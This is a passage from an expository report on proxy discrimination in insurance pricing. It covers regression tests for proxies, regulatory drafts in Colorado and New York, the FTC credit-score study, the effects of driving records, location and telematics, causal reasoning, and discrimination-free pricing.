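Only the second row, which removes the proxy effect, charges exactly the $100 difference in expected loss that comes from the towns themselves. It fails the other two criteria, since group 1 still pays more on average and has a higher loss ratio. To equalize the loss ratios without pricing on group, the insurer would have to deliberately use town as a stand-in for group, charging $496 more in town B, nearly five times what the town's own risk supports.

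Because the criteria give different results, Huang and Hooker want the auditor to fix the criterion, the controls and the tolerance before seeing any data. They found that New York's proposed guidance of January 2024 lists several measures of disparity but does not specify whether to apply them to raw outcomes or to what remains after controls. An insurer in the two towns could have followed the guidance and reported either a disparity of $101 or none.

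## Testing whether a variable keeps its weight when race is added

The added-variable test addresses whether an insurer charges more in town B because of the town or because of who lives there, which a gap in average prices cannot show, with or without controls. An analyst fits a model without the protected characteristic, then adds it and measures how much the coefficient of a suspect variable changes. If the variable was partly acting as a proxy for the characteristic, its coefficient should change.

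### The omitted-variable formula

Econometricians call the underlying problem omitted-variable bias. A regression that leaves out something relevant credits its effect to whichever included variables correlate with it. For losses in the two towns, the two models are

loss = m + φ × town + error

loss = m′ + φ′ × town + κ × group + error

where town is 1 in town B and 0 in town A, and group is 1 for members of group 1 and 0 for everyone else. A simple formula links the two town coefficients:

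φ − φ′ = κ × δ

Here κ is the difference in loss between the groups within a town, and δ is the difference in group 1's share between the towns. The proxy effect is their product, which is $200 × 0.5 = $100 in the two towns. Adding group to the model therefore lowers the town coefficient from $200 to $100. If the models contain other rating variables, δ is the link between town and group after holding those variables constant.

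| What raises expected loss | Group 1 share, A and B | Town coefficient without group | Town coefficient with group | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town only | 20%, 70% | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Group only | 20%, 70% | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Town and group | 20%, 70% | $200 | $100 | $100 |
| Town and group | 70%, 20% | $0 | $100 | −$100 |

Unlike the evidence in a rate filing, this test distinguishes the case where only town matters from the case where only group matters. It also detects the proxy effect in the last row, where the groups pay the same on average and the effect hides a real difference between the towns.

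Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, paired this test with a remedy, which they illustrated with data used to predict which unemployed workers will struggle to find jobs. They keep the coefficients from the fuller model but give everyone the average value of the protected characteristic. In the two towns, this again gives prices of $490 and $590, each of which is $50 away from the town's average loss. If a supervisor banned pricing by town, the flat price of $540 would be $100 away from each town's average loss.

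Prince and Schwarcz propose models of this kind as one remedy for proxy discrimination. They also propose requiring firms to collect data on protected classes, which both the test and the remedy need.

The test also needs many claims. With 10,000 drivers in each town and annual losses that have a standard deviation of $3,400, the shift has a standard error of about $28, so a $100 shift is easy to detect. With 1,000 drivers in each town, the standard error is about $88, and an analyst could easily miss a real proxy effect of $100. An insurer would need about 9,700 drivers across both towns to have an 80% chance of detecting it, according to Huang and Hooker's sample-size formula.

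Errors in estimated race also reduce the change in the town coefficient. If a random 20% of drivers are assigned to the wrong group, the measured difference between neighbors falls from $200 to $98, and the measured difference in group shares falls from 50 points to 30. The town coefficient then drops by $29 instead of $100. Using each driver's probability of belonging to group 1 instead of a yes-or-no label avoids this reduction if the probabilities are accurate and names help distinguish neighbors of different groups.

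### Section 8 of Colorado's draft

Section 8 of the Colorado Division of Insurance's draft rule for life insurers uses the added-variable test. The section applies only to an insurer whose approval or price gap is large enough under section 6 or 7. The insurer fits two regressions to its approval decisions or its premium rates. One contains all its external and traditional variables, and the other adds indicators for estimated race. If the coefficient of any external variable differs between the two models, both that variable and the model that uses it count as unfairly discriminatory under the draft, and the insurer must immediately take reasonable steps to fix the problem.

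The draft sets no minimum difference and uses no standard error, so a difference due to chance alone would trigger its test. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 drivers in each town, and its prices differ from the fitted equation by about $20 for reasons unrelated to group. Those differences will still correlate slightly with group by chance. The town coefficient would typically move by about 40 cents, and the insurer would have to remedy a variable that has nothing wrong with it.

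The rule also treats a coefficient that rises when race is added to the model the same as one that falls, although the two changes call for opposite corrections. It compares only external variables, so the coefficient on prescription history, which the draft classes as traditional, could shift by any amount without consequence.

Approval decisions raise a further problem, because a variable's coefficient in a logistic regression can change when race is added even if the variable is unrelated to race. Suppose an insurer approves 50% of group 0 applicants with low scores and 80% of those with high scores. For group 1, the figures are 20% and 50%. Half the applicants at each score level belong to group 1, so the score cannot stand in for group. Within each group, a high score multiplies the odds of approval by 4, which gives a coefficient of 1.39. In the combined data, approval rates are 35%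 and 65% and the coefficient is 1.24, so adding group raises it to 1.39. The insurer does treat the groups differently, but a supervisor relying on this test would wrongly attribute the difference to the score.

During the consultation, the American Academy of Actuaries raised the more basic objection that a regression estimates its coefficients jointly, so adding a variable often changes the existing ones. It offered to help set a threshold. Leong and colleagues list two important unknowns in the rule, one of which is how large a difference must be to count. When the life insurers' association proposed its own version in 2024, the Academy suggested inserting "materially" before "contributing" in the step that identifies variables, and asked how an insurer could remedy a problem without removing the variable.

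### Losses or prices

A tolerance would deal with the trivial shifts but not with a larger flaw. Section 8 tests for proxies in approvals and premiums, but never in claims.

The insurer in the two towns sets its price from town alone, charging $440, plus $200 in town B. A regression of price on town therefore fits perfectly. Neighbors pay the same price whatever their group, so when group is added, κ is zero and the town coefficient stays at $200. The same is true in every row of the table above. If the analyst uses prices, the shift is always zero, even where town is purely a stand-in for group.

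If Colorado's draft applied to this insurer, the insurer would have to go on to section 8 because of the $101 gap, since section 7 does not allow town as a control. Both regressions in section 8 would give town a coefficient of $200, so the insurer would have nothing to remedy, even though the proxy effect accounts for about half of the gap.

The Federal Trade Commission avoided this problem in its 2007 test of credit scores by using claims costs as the outcome. Life insurers cannot easily do the same because they wait so long for claims.

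Regressions on prices do sometimes produce shifts, and one cause is an equation of the wrong form. Suppose an insurer starts from $400, multiplies by 1.25 in town B and by 1.5 for an old car, and that these prices match expected losses for both groups. The four combinations of town and car are equally common. A linear regression adds the two effects instead of multiplying them, so it predicts $737.50 for an old car in town B, where the insurer charges $750. If group 1 makes up 80% of these drivers and 20% of all others, adding a group indicator accounts for part of this error and lowers the town coefficient from $125 to $122. Town has no proxy effect here, but it would be unfairly discriminatory under section 8. If the analyst took logarithms of the prices first, the multiplication would become addition and the shift would disappear.

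The other cause is that the auditor lacks one of the insurer's inputs. Suppose only town and credit affect losses, and the insurer charges $100 more in town B and another $100 for poor credit. In both towns, 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 have poor credit. An auditor without the credit data finds a town coefficient of $120, because group 1 makes up a larger share of town B. The coefficient falls to $100 when the auditor adds group to the regression. The insurer's actual surcharge for town B is $100, and the town's risk fully justifies it.

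So adding race to a regression on prices can change a variable's coefficient when there is no proxy effect and leave it unchanged when there is one. Huang and Hooker nevertheless interpret New York's January 2024 proposal as compatible with this kind of test. The proposal asked insurers to identify variables that "cause differences in outcomes for protected classes". In the two-town example, town causes the entire $101 difference in average prices, but its coefficient in a price regression does not change when race is added.

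Comparing average prices with average losses does not settle the question either. Leong and colleagues quote a May 2024 review by the District of Columbia's insurance department, which found that Black drivers, and to a lesser degree Hispanic drivers, paid more for car insurance than white and Asian drivers, but that the gap in losses was even larger. The department concluded that "a difference in premiums by race is not sufficient to establish bias". That is correct, but there could still be a proxy effect. In the two towns, group 1 pays $101 more and costs $251 more, and the proxy effect is still $100.

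### The Illinois audit

Huang and Hooker ran the test on prices, using the Illinois quotes that ProPublica had collected. For each of the 34 insurers, they regressed the logarithm of the quote on the logarithm of the state's average loss per insured car, then added the indicator for mostly minority ZIP codes. They flagged an insurer if the coefficient on average loss changed significantly and by more than 10%. They call the 10% threshold a researcher judgment.

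Their result depends heavily on how they calculate the standard error of the shift. If they treat the two coefficients as independent estimates, no insurer has a significant shift. With their corrected formula, all 34 do, and 16 of those also pass the 10% threshold, with shifts of 10.2% to 22.2%. (The paper gives the number as 17 in places.) The correction is the last term of

Var(φ̂ − φ̂′) = Var(φ̂) + Var(φ̂′) − 2 Cov(φ̂, φ̂′)

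where the hats mark estimates. Both regressions use the same quotes, so an unusual set of ZIP codes pushes both coefficients in the same direction, and most of the error cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other. Leaving out the covariance counts that shared error twice. In Illinois the correction cut the standard errors by 92% on average.

The correction also applies to two regressions on the same claims, because they share their errors, though Huang and Hooker present it as a consequence of insurers setting prices by a fixed formula. In the loss regressions for the two towns, with 10,000 drivers in each, the town coefficient has a standard error of $48 without group and $56 with it. The $100 shift in the coefficient has a standard error of $28, but treating the two estimates as independent gives $74, which makes the shift look insignificant. Huang and Hooker trace the uncorrected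 formula to a 1978 specification test by the economist Jerry Hausman, but that test subtracts one variance from the other, which also gives about $28 here.

It is also unclear whether any regulator would have cleared the Illinois insurers. Colorado's draft rule uses no standard error, so all 34 would have failed it without any correction.

The finding is also weaker because the test adds no evidence of proxy discrimination beyond the price gaps already measured. The omitted-variable formula applies to prices as well as losses, and κ in a price regression is the conditional price gap. All the insurers quoted for the same ZIP codes, so δ is the same for each of them. Dividing each insurer's published shift by its published price gap, in logarithms, gives about 0.09 every time.

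The 10% threshold does rank the insurers differently, because it divides the shift by the coefficient on average loss.

| Insurer | Price gap | Shift in the coefficient | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers Automobile | $127 | 22.2% | Yes |
| USAA Casualty | $35 | 11.5% | Yes |
| Metropolitan Group | $120 | 9.3% | No |
| Garrison | $34 | 7.8% | No |

Only USAA Casualty is flagged, although its price gap is less than a third of Metropolitan Group's. Its quotes rise by about 0.7% when a ZIP code's average loss rises by 10%, compared with about 2.7% at Metropolitan Group, so a small shift of the same size is a larger share of USAA Casualty's coefficient.

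The corrected standard errors may also be too small. Farmers Automobile's price gap is about 7 standard errors from zero, but its shift, which is that gap multiplied by 0.09, is 12.6 standard errors from zero. Huang and Hooker calculate the gap's standard error from residuals and the shift's from prices, which may explain the mismatch. Recalculating with the ZIP codes treated as fixed would not change the count of 34, because every gap is at least 7 standard errors from zero.

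The test examined the state's average loss per car, an odd variable to suspect as a proxy because it is the auditor's measure of risk. Huang and Hooker note that it is the only such measure in the public data. The auditor lacks the insurers' own territory factors, which account for all the variation in an insurer's quotes because the driver never changed. The auditor's price equation explained 44% of that variation on average. If the equation had included the territory factors, adding race would not have shifted any coefficient.

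### Models without coefficients

Boosted trees have no town coefficient to compare, but an analyst can fit them to claims twice, with and without group, and see how the predicted loss changes when a driver moves from town A to town B. The prediction rises by $200 without group in the model, and by $100 with group included and held fixed. Refitting the trees on a different random sample also changes them somewhat, so the analyst has to refit several times to learn how much change to expect from sampling alone.

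Another option is to fit a simple regression to the trees' prices and test its coefficients. This brings back the problems of using prices, and it can fail completely when variables act together. In the earlier example where address and age of car identify group 1 only in combination, δ is zero for both variables. Their coefficients are zero both before and after group enters the regression, although the trees have reconstructed group perfectly. Only the $200 coefficient on group shows that the model is pricing by group.

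Computer scientists have therefore looked for proxies inside models. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) gives algorithms for finding and removing them. It argues that measuring unequal outcomes does not identify their cause or suggest a repair. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) defines a proxy as any part of a model that both influences its output and is statistically associated with the protected characteristic. A part can combine several variables, so such a search could find a proxy formed by address and car together.

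However, the definition is too broad to separate the two simple versions of the towns, since town meets it in both. Huang and Hooker describe a cruder check with the same problem, which trains a model to predict group from the permitted variables. Such methods identify possible proxies, but a supervisor still needs claims data to learn which of these variables are sound measures of risk.

Removing a suspected proxy can also increase discrimination. In a simulation in *Repairing without Retraining* (2019), the outcome depended mainly on whether two features matched, and both were proxies for group membership. Deleting one of them and refitting the model raised measured discrimination from 14.0% to 24.8%.

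### What a shift supports

A large shift in a variable's coefficient when race is added to a loss regression is good evidence that the original coefficient included extra costs associated with the protected group, but it does not explain those costs. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) defines proxy discrimination by how a prediction would change if someone changed the proxy, and points out that this generally cannot be determined from observed data without knowing the causal structure. If the cause is something the insurer could record, such as commuting distance, the insurer can rate on that instead. If nobody can find such a variable, the supervisor can still ask the insurer to use the town coefficient from the model that includes race. Whether the original price was unlawful still depends on the legal definition.

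The supervisor should judge the size of the change in dollars as well as percentages. A surcharge that falls from $2 to $1 has changed by 50%, but a $1 difference does little harm to anyone. In the last row of the towns table, the coefficient starts at zero, so the percentage change is undefined even though the proxy effect is $100.

A small shift may mean that the variable carries little information about race, or that race makes little difference to losses. It may also come from poor estimates of race or too few claims. If an insurer reports a shift of $10 with a standard error of $28, the 90% confidence interval runs from −$36 to $56, so the supervisor cannot rule out a proxy effect of $56. Mislabeling customers' race would make the estimated shift too small, and the interval does not account for that error.

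If a variable's weight in a loss regression stays the same when race is added, and the data are ample and the group labels accurate, the supervisor can conclude that the variable has no proxy effect on its own among that insurer's customers, given the other variables in the model. A combination of variables could still have a proxy effect. If the weight stays the same in a price regression, the auditor may only have reproduced the insurer's formula, and the supervisor has learned nothing about why the formula includes town.

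## Credit scores, driving records and location as disputed evidence of risk

Supervisors rarely doubt that credit scores, driving records and location predict car insurance claims. They disagree about why, and about how much of the predictive power comes from correlation with race. There is more evidence on credit scores than on the other two, because a federal agency has applied the added-variable test to them using claims data.

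### Credit scores and claims

A credit-based insurance score condenses a customer's credit history, including late payments, debts and the age of accounts, into a number that predicts claims. US insurers began using these scores in the mid-1990s, and in 2003 Congress told the Federal Trade Commission to find out whether the scores act as a proxy for race.

The Federal Trade Commission's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) uses data on 1.4 million car insurance policies that five companies had in force in 2000 and 2001. The Commission added race data from the Social Security Administration and weighted the policies to match the country's car owners. After allowing for age, driving history and other rating variables, it found that insurers paid 1.7 times as much in property damage claims for the tenth of customers with the lowest scores as for the tenth with the highest. Customers with low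 scores filed more claims, but their claims were mostly no larger. Even in the lowest tenth, there were only 12 collision claims a year for every 100 cars, so a low score is weak evidence about any one driver.

The Commission predicted every customer's losses with and without the score to see how scores would affect each group. It used predicted losses because it could not tell which actual premiums already reflected scores. It then repeated the calculation with score effects taken from a model that also included race, ethnicity and neighborhood income.

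| Group | Median customer's percentile in the score ranking | Change in predicted loss when the score is added | Same change, with score effects from the model that includes race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 23rd | +10.0% | +8.9% |
| Hispanic | 32nd | +4.2% | +3.5% |
| White | 54th | −1.6% | −1.4% |
| Asian | 52nd | −4.9% | −4.8% |

The Commission attributes the difference between the last two columns to the proxy effect. For Black customers, this effect accounts for 1.1 of the 10 percentage points that the score adds to predicted loss. If their predicted loss were $500 without the score, the score would add $50, including $5.50 from the proxy effect. For Hispanic customers, the score adds less, but the proxy effect makes up a larger share of the increase, about a sixth.

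Adding scores to the model lowered Asian customers' predicted losses by more than their scores would suggest. The Commission traced this to the model putting less weight on being a recent customer and on buying low liability limits, both of which were common among Asian and Hispanic customers.

The proxy effect also varied by type of cover. For property damage liability, Black and white customers had similar losses after allowing for other rating variables, so there was little racial difference in losses for the score to reflect, and the Commission found no proxy effect. For bodily injury liability, insurers paid 48% more for Black customers than for comparable white customers. Adding race to the bodily injury model lowered the ratio of losses in the lowest-scoring tenth to those in the highest-scoring tenth from 2.20 to 2.10. The largest change was in comprehensive cover, which includes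 theft, where the ratio fell from 1.95 to 1.74.

The figure for comprehensive cover is probably too high. The Commission based its measure of location on crash claims, which are a poor guide to theft. If Black customers more often lived in areas with more theft, race would have stood in for location in the model, shifting weight from the score to race. The Commission also identified some Hispanic customers by surname and estimated some customers' race from their census block. Errors from these methods have the opposite effect, usually making a proxy effect look smaller than it is.

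The Commission also tried to build a score that predicted losses equally well but differed less between groups, and failed. When it controlled for race, ethnicity and income while choosing credit variables, it selected 13 of the same 15 variables it had chosen without those controls.

### The dispute over the Commission's data

The five insurers gave their data voluntarily. Harbour (2007) objected in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour* that the Commission could have compelled a broad group of companies to answer under oath, as it had in its studies of gasoline prices and generic drugs. The Commission could not verify the files it received, which probably included too few high-risk drivers. She thought the true proxy effect might be larger.

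The majority replied in its statement (Federal Trade Commission, 2007) that nearly all large statistical studies involve choices on which reasonable people differ. Leibowitz (2007), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Jon Leibowitz*, accepted that scores were not principally a proxy for race but called the results "no cause for celebration". Consumer and civil rights groups compared the study to research on smoking that used data selected by tobacco companies (Consumer Federation of America, *Consumer and Civil Rights Groups Reject Federal Report on Insurance Credit Scoring*, 2007).

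The objection is serious, but it is easier to see how insurers could have exaggerated the link between scores and claims than how they could have hidden a proxy effect. To hide one, they would have had to select policies by race and claims together, and the Commission had to get its data on race from another agency. The Commission also found the link between scores and claims in a separate industry database, although for collision cover it was much weaker in the months after the study period.

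### What Texas did not test

The Texas Department of Insurance had already studied the question with data on individual policyholders. In 2004 it found that Black and Hispanic policyholders tended to have worse credit scores than white and Asian ones. Its second report (Montemayor, 2005) covered almost two million vehicle-years of car insurance. The tenth of policyholders with the worst scores typically had 1.5 to 2 times the claims of the tenth with the best, even after the department accounted for other rating variables.

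Montemayor had suspected that credit stood in for an unlawful factor, and wrote that proof would have given him legal grounds for a ban. He concluded that the study did not support his suspicion, because credit improved predictions and was not "a precise indicator of one's race".

Neither reason rules out a proxy effect. In the two-town example, town improves predictions and is an imprecise indicator of group, yet only group affects losses. The department's list of variables for predicting claims includes territory, driving record and age, but not race, so the department did not test whether credit kept its weight once race was in the model.

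### Why credit might predict claims

The Commission considered several explanations for why people with low credit scores have higher losses. People who are careful with money may also drive carefully. People in financial trouble may be distracted by stress, or may claim for small damage that others would pay for themselves. Households with low scores may share cars and so put more miles on each one. They may also spend less on maintenance, which is the only explanation the Commission tested. If maintenance were the main cause, scores should matter much less for new cars. Among the oldest cars, the tenth of drivers with the lowest scores had 1.81 times the losses of the tenth with the highest. Among the newest cars, the ratio was 1.68, so maintenance explains little of the difference.

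These explanations suggest different remedies. If mileage is the reason, an insurer could measure mileage and rely less on credit. If people with little money claim more often for small damage, the insurer's costs are higher, but the surcharge falls on customers for being short of money rather than for driving badly.

Whatever the explanation, the surcharge should match the difference in losses, and newer evidence raises doubts that it does. On behalf of the advocacy group Texas Appleseed, Baddour (2026) gave Texas legislators preliminary results from insurers' filings in *Senate Committee on Business and Commerce Interim Charge Hearing*. In 67% of car insurance filings, a customer with poor credit paid more than double what an otherwise identical customer with excellent credit paid, and in 16% at least triple. For home insurance, the figures were 70% and at least 26%.

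The Commission's data showed losses 1.7 to 2.2 times as high in the lowest tenth of scores as in the highest, depending on the cover. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the filings, because the claims data are 25 years old and the filings may compare customers with more extreme scores. But if a company triples a price when its losses only double, the surcharge fails the traditional test of matching price to loss, and a supervisor can reject it without data on race.

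Checking this requires the insurers' models. Texas law makes them public, but only 35% of the car insurers in Baddour's data had provided theirs. Congress also has too little data on how home insurers set prices, and House and Senate Democrats were seeking more in August (Davidson, 2026, *Dems cite climate concerns to probe insurers' use of credit scores*).

### Bans on credit scoring

By 2007 Hawaii had banned the use of credit information in car insurance by statute, and California and Massachusetts had effectively banned it through rate regulation. Another 27 states had adopted rules similar to a 2002 model act from the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), which allows credit scoring but forbids insurers to raise a rate or refuse a customer based on credit alone.

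After a bill to ban credit scoring in insurance rates stalled in 2021, Washington's commissioner, Mike Kreidler, issued an emergency rule in its place, which a judge struck down, according to State of Reform, a policy news site. Kreidler adopted another rule in February 2022. A second judge overturned it that July (La Corte, 2022, *Washington judge overturns insurance rate credit scoring ban*).

Insurance Journal (2022) reported that the second judge held that Kreidler could not use the general rule against unfairly discriminatory rates to "eliminate all meaning" from a specific law that lets insurers use credit history. The Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner (2022) announced that Kreidler would not appeal. Montemayor had similarly told Texas legislators that a ban would probably require a change in statute. When a legislature has expressly permitted a variable, a supervisor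 who objects to its effect on protected groups may have little power to remove it.

Insurers' trade groups said that Kreidler's rule had raised rates for more than a million policyholders, especially low-risk seniors. A ban on credit scores would plausibly raise prices for more customers than it lowered, since the Commission had estimated that using scores lowered predicted losses for 59% of customers and raised them for 41%. However, customers whose prices fall under a ban tend to see larger changes.

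### Traffic violations

Driving records seem easier to defend. Montemayor contrasted credit with driving record, which has an obvious causal link to risk. But a record lists only violations that led to a conviction, and convictions depend on where police patrol and whom they stop as well as on how people drive.

Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 drivers, of whom 200 speed regularly. Speeders cost an insurer $800 a year and other drivers cost $400, so both groups cost $480 on average. Each year, police ticket 20% of the speeders in group 0 and 40% of those in group 1. The insurer charges drivers with a ticket $800, which is what they cost. Drivers with clean records pay about $460, because some of them are speeders whom the police missed.

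| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeders | 200 | 200 |
| Speeders with a ticket | 40 | 80 |
| Average loss | $480 | $480 |
| Average price | $473 | $487 |

Group 1 pays more although it drives no worse. The added-variable test does not detect the problem, because adding group to the loss model raises the ticket surcharge only from $340 to about $343. The surcharge is accurate, since every ticketed driver costs $800. The unfairness comes from group 0's speeders who were not ticketed and so pay the clean-record price. Comparing each group's average price with its average losses would reveal it.

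The result changes if police also ticket safe drivers. If they ticketed 40 of group 1's nonspeeders, ticketed drivers would cost $700 on average, but those in group 1 would cost $667 and those in group 0 $800. A ticket would then be weaker evidence of risk for group 1. A supervisor could check for this by comparing the losses of ticketed drivers in each group, but would need data on race and a large number of claims.

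Records of at-fault accidents depend less on the police than convictions do, although someone still has to report the crash and decide who caused it. The Texas Department of Insurance combined accidents and serious convictions into one set of points, so its finding that driving record was about as important as credit does not show how well convictions alone predict claims.

### Location

Where a car is kept affects its expected loss through traffic, theft, repair prices and medical costs, but in segregated cities location is also correlated with race. Frees and Huang describe an older practice, redlining, in which insurers avoided districts where many Black people lived.

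The Commission also applied its proxy test to location, using its own measure of each area's risk. Adding this measure raised predicted losses by 5.4% for Black customers, 3.3% for Hispanic customers and 4.4% for Asian customers. With race, ethnicity and income held constant, the increases were 4.7%, 2.2% and 3.6%. The Commission described the proxy effects of location and credit as proportionally similar. For Hispanic customers, however, these controls removed about a third of location's effect and about a sixth of credit's.

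The remaining effect of territory may reflect something other than roads, such as the age of local cars or how often residents drive to work. An insurer can narrow down the cause by adding direct measures to its model, such as traffic counts, theft rates and repair costs. If territory still has a large effect, a supervisor has more reason to examine who lives in each territory.

The size of the territory also matters. In Baddour's focus groups, Texans accepted broad regional differences, particularly for storms, but thought that ZIP codes unfairly targeted lower-income communities. Smaller territories can capture the risk of a dangerous junction more accurately, but they can also follow the boundaries of segregated neighborhoods more closely, and they have fewer claims, which makes it harder to tell the two apart. The Illinois price gaps nearly vanished within Chicago, so their size depends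 heavily on the areas being compared.

### Telematics

An insurer that records speed, braking and mileage can find out how someone drives without relying on the police or a credit bureau. In the speeding example, it could charge every speeder $800 and everyone else $400, and both groups would pay $480 on average. Telematics could also help explain why credit scores predict claims. If low-scoring customers have more claims because they drive more, the effect of credit should shrink once the model includes recorded mileage.

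But devices also record things that drivers do not fully control. A nurse who works nights drives at a more dangerous time than a colleague who works days. Someone who commutes through heavy traffic brakes hard more often than an equally careful driver on an empty road. A group that works more night shifts or lives in more congested areas will have worse scores. The extra risk may be real, but a discount described as a reward for good driving would depend partly on working hours and address.

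Insurers can correct for road conditions by comparing each driver with others on the same roads, but this requires precise location data. Such data could show regular visits to a church, mosque or clinic, which would reveal more about a driver's protected characteristics than a ZIP code does.

Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to Federal Insurance Office* (2021) urged federal officials to study whether telematics programs discriminate unfairly or misuse personal information. Texas sued General Motors in 2024, alleging that it unlawfully collected drivers' data and sold it to companies including insurers. In July 2026, a bill to allow discounts for good driving was moving through California's legislature, according to Insurance Journal's *California Bill to Let Insurers to Use Driver Telematics Mulled by Legislature* (2026).

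### Drawing the causes

Several of these disputes are about causes, and a diagram can make them easier to follow. It shows the protected characteristic, the rating variables, the loss and any other relevant factors, with an arrow from one to another wherever the first directly affects the second.

In the two towns, suppose that segregation leads more of group 1 to live in town B, whose heavier traffic causes crashes. Suppose also that members of group 1 work farther from home in both towns, and that the extra miles add $200 to their expected losses. The insurer does not record mileage. The diagram has four arrows:

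- group → town
- town → loss
- group → miles
- miles → loss

Group affects loss through both town and miles driven. Town affects loss only directly, by $100. But town also predicts miles, because group influences both, so an insurer that prices on town alone charges for town's direct effect plus a $100 proxy effect from the link between town and miles. Holding group constant removes the proxy effect, which is why the adjusted prices of $490 and $590 differ by only $100.

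Claims data cannot confirm that the diagram is right. Town B's roads might be no more dangerous than town A's, but people with little money might tend to live there and drive older cars with worse brakes. The insurer could see the same losses for each town and group. The $100 that remained after holding group constant would then come from the cars, and moving a driver from town A to town B would not change the expected loss. To choose between the two explanations, the insurer needs information from outside its claims file, such as traffic counts, vehicle inspections or the records of drivers who have moved.

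Even a correct diagram does not determine which paths the law should allow. A legislature might accept anything that predicts losses, which permits prices of $440 and $640. It might accept the effect of a town's roads but not the connection through group, which gives $490 and $590. Or it might object that segregation put group 1 on the more dangerous roads, and refuse to let the path from group through town affect the price. With town as the only rating variable, the insurer would then have to charge everyone $540. All three positions fit the same diagram and data, but they differ on whether a driver should pay for a risk that is real but partly results from past discrimination.

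The third position resembles counterfactual fairness, which requires a person's price to be the same as if they had belonged to another group. Boonen and colleagues point out that insurers have trouble specifying a causal model, estimating what would have happened to a customer, and turning the answer into an enforceable rule. They propose measuring counterfactual fairness by comparing the predicted prices of men and women with similar permitted features. In the two towns, that measure would compare neighbors, who pay the same, so it would show no problem at $440 and $640. It doesn't account for the possibility that a person might have lived in the other town had they belonged to another group.

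In a 2025 paper cited by Boonen and colleagues, Côté, Côté and Charpentier used causal inference to compare five approaches to fair pricing. Côté and colleagues later treated causality as one of three dimensions of fairness, along with matching prices to losses and sharing costs across groups. They assume that no unmeasured factor affects both the variables and the losses, and that the data contain no selection bias. The first assumption would fail if drivers' cars, rather than the roads, explained town B's losses. The second fails if the insurer's claims record omits some groups' losses more often than others'.

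### When the claims record is skewed

Every test that uses losses relies on the insurer's record of what it paid. That amount depends on whether customers report their losses, how the insurer investigates them and how much it agrees to pay.

A group can look like worse drivers when it is only more likely to file claims. This matters most for cover on the customer's own car, because after a crash that damages someone else's property, the other driver usually makes the claim. The Commission found that credit scores also predicted property damage liability claims, so a tendency to file small claims cannot fully explain why scores predict claims. Reporting can still differ for liability claims, though, because a driver with savings can pay the other party directly and keep a minor crash off the record.

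Unequal payment distorts the record in the opposite direction. Suppose two groups of homeowners each suffer $500 of covered damage a year on average. The insurer pays group 0's claims in full, but disputes more of group 1's claims and pays only 90% of their total value. Its records show losses of $500 and $450. If both groups are charged the average, $475, group 1's loss ratio is 0.95 and group 0's is 1.05, so a supervisor could notice the difference. If a rating variable such as location identified the groups well enough for the insurer to charge group 1 $450 and group 0 $500, both loss ratios would be 1.00. Group 1's price would appear fair, even though its policy paid for only part of the covered damage. Delays and extra paperwork would not appear in the loss figures.

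This affects how to read some of the Commission's other results. For the policies it studied, insurers paid out 80 cents per premium dollar for Black customers and 81 cents for Hispanic customers, against 62 cents for white customers. An insurer could cite these figures as evidence that Black and Hispanic customers were not overcharged for their risk. If insurers had underpaid those customers' claims, the true differences would be larger. If customers with less money claimed more often for minor damage, the figures would overstate differences in how people drive, but not in what they cost the insurer.

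*Huskey v. State Farm*, a proposed class action in federal court in Illinois, alleges that software for detecting possible fraud led State Farm to scrutinize Black homeowners' claims more closely. Jacqueline Huskey filed the suit in December 2022 against State Farm, which the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* describes as the country's largest home insurer. The plaintiffs cite a study in which State Farm asked Black customers for extra information more often and took longer to process their claims (NPR Illinois, 2022). They put the probability that chance explains these differences at less than 1% and less than 5%. Those figures make chance an unlikely explanation but do not identify the cause, which could be software, individual employees or differences in the claims themselves.

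In September 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed part of the case but allowed a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act to proceed. Kendall wrote that the plaintiffs "plausibly allege a connection" between State Farm's policy and the disparities, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023). On that claim, she decided only whether the allegations were sufficient. She also rejected State Farm's defense under the 1945 law that protects state insurance regulation, but left open whether it could apply later.

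According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, a magistrate judge in February 2024 limited the first phase of evidence gathering to algorithmic tools that sort suspicious or complex claims from straightforward ones. The judge observed that the plaintiffs did not know whether such tools existed and that State Farm did not seem entirely sure. The judge left statistical data on claims across the proposed class for a second phase. In January 2025 the court granted State Farm a protective order and denied the plaintiffs' motion to compel more evidence. As of February 2026 the parties were still gathering evidence, and the court had not certified a class or decided whether State Farm discriminated.

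## Measuring and removing the proxy effect in a learned model

Boosted trees and neural networks have no coefficients for a supervisor to inspect, and they can reconstruct a protected characteristic from combinations of variables that nobody thought to check. Huang (2026), in *When algorithms set your premium*, reports law professor Daniel Schwarcz's view that such models will inevitably act as proxies for a protected characteristic whenever that characteristic predicts losses. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to measure the proxy effect in a model's prices, and to correct those prices, without needing to understand how the model works inside.

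### Averaging over the characteristic

The unawareness price weights each group's expected loss by that group's share among customers with the same features, and this is how the features come to carry information about the group. The discrimination-free price of Lindholm and colleagues uses the same weights for everyone:

h(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P*(d), summed over every value of d

Here μ(x, d) is still the expected loss of someone with features x and characteristic d. P*(d) is a fixed set of weights, usually each group's share of all the insurer's customers. Group 1 makes up 45% of the drivers in the two towns, so the prices are

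Town A: 0.55 × $400 + 0.45 × $600 = $490

Town B: 0.55 × $500 + 0.45 × $700 = $590

These are the corrected prices from the earlier comparisons. They bring in the same total as $440 and $640 and cut the group price gap from about $101 to about $50. A gap remains because most of group 1 lives in town B, which costs more to insure in its own right. Prices rise by $50 in town A, where 200 group 1 drivers live, and fall by $50 in town B, where 700 live. On average, group 1 pays $28 less and group 0 pays $23 more.

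Deleting the town variable would close the gap completely, but the insurer would then charge everyone $540 despite the real difference in risk between the towns.

The method works with any kind of model. The insurer fits the model with the protected characteristic included, runs it for each customer once per group, and averages the results using the fixed weights. The insurer does not need to know which variables were acting as proxies.

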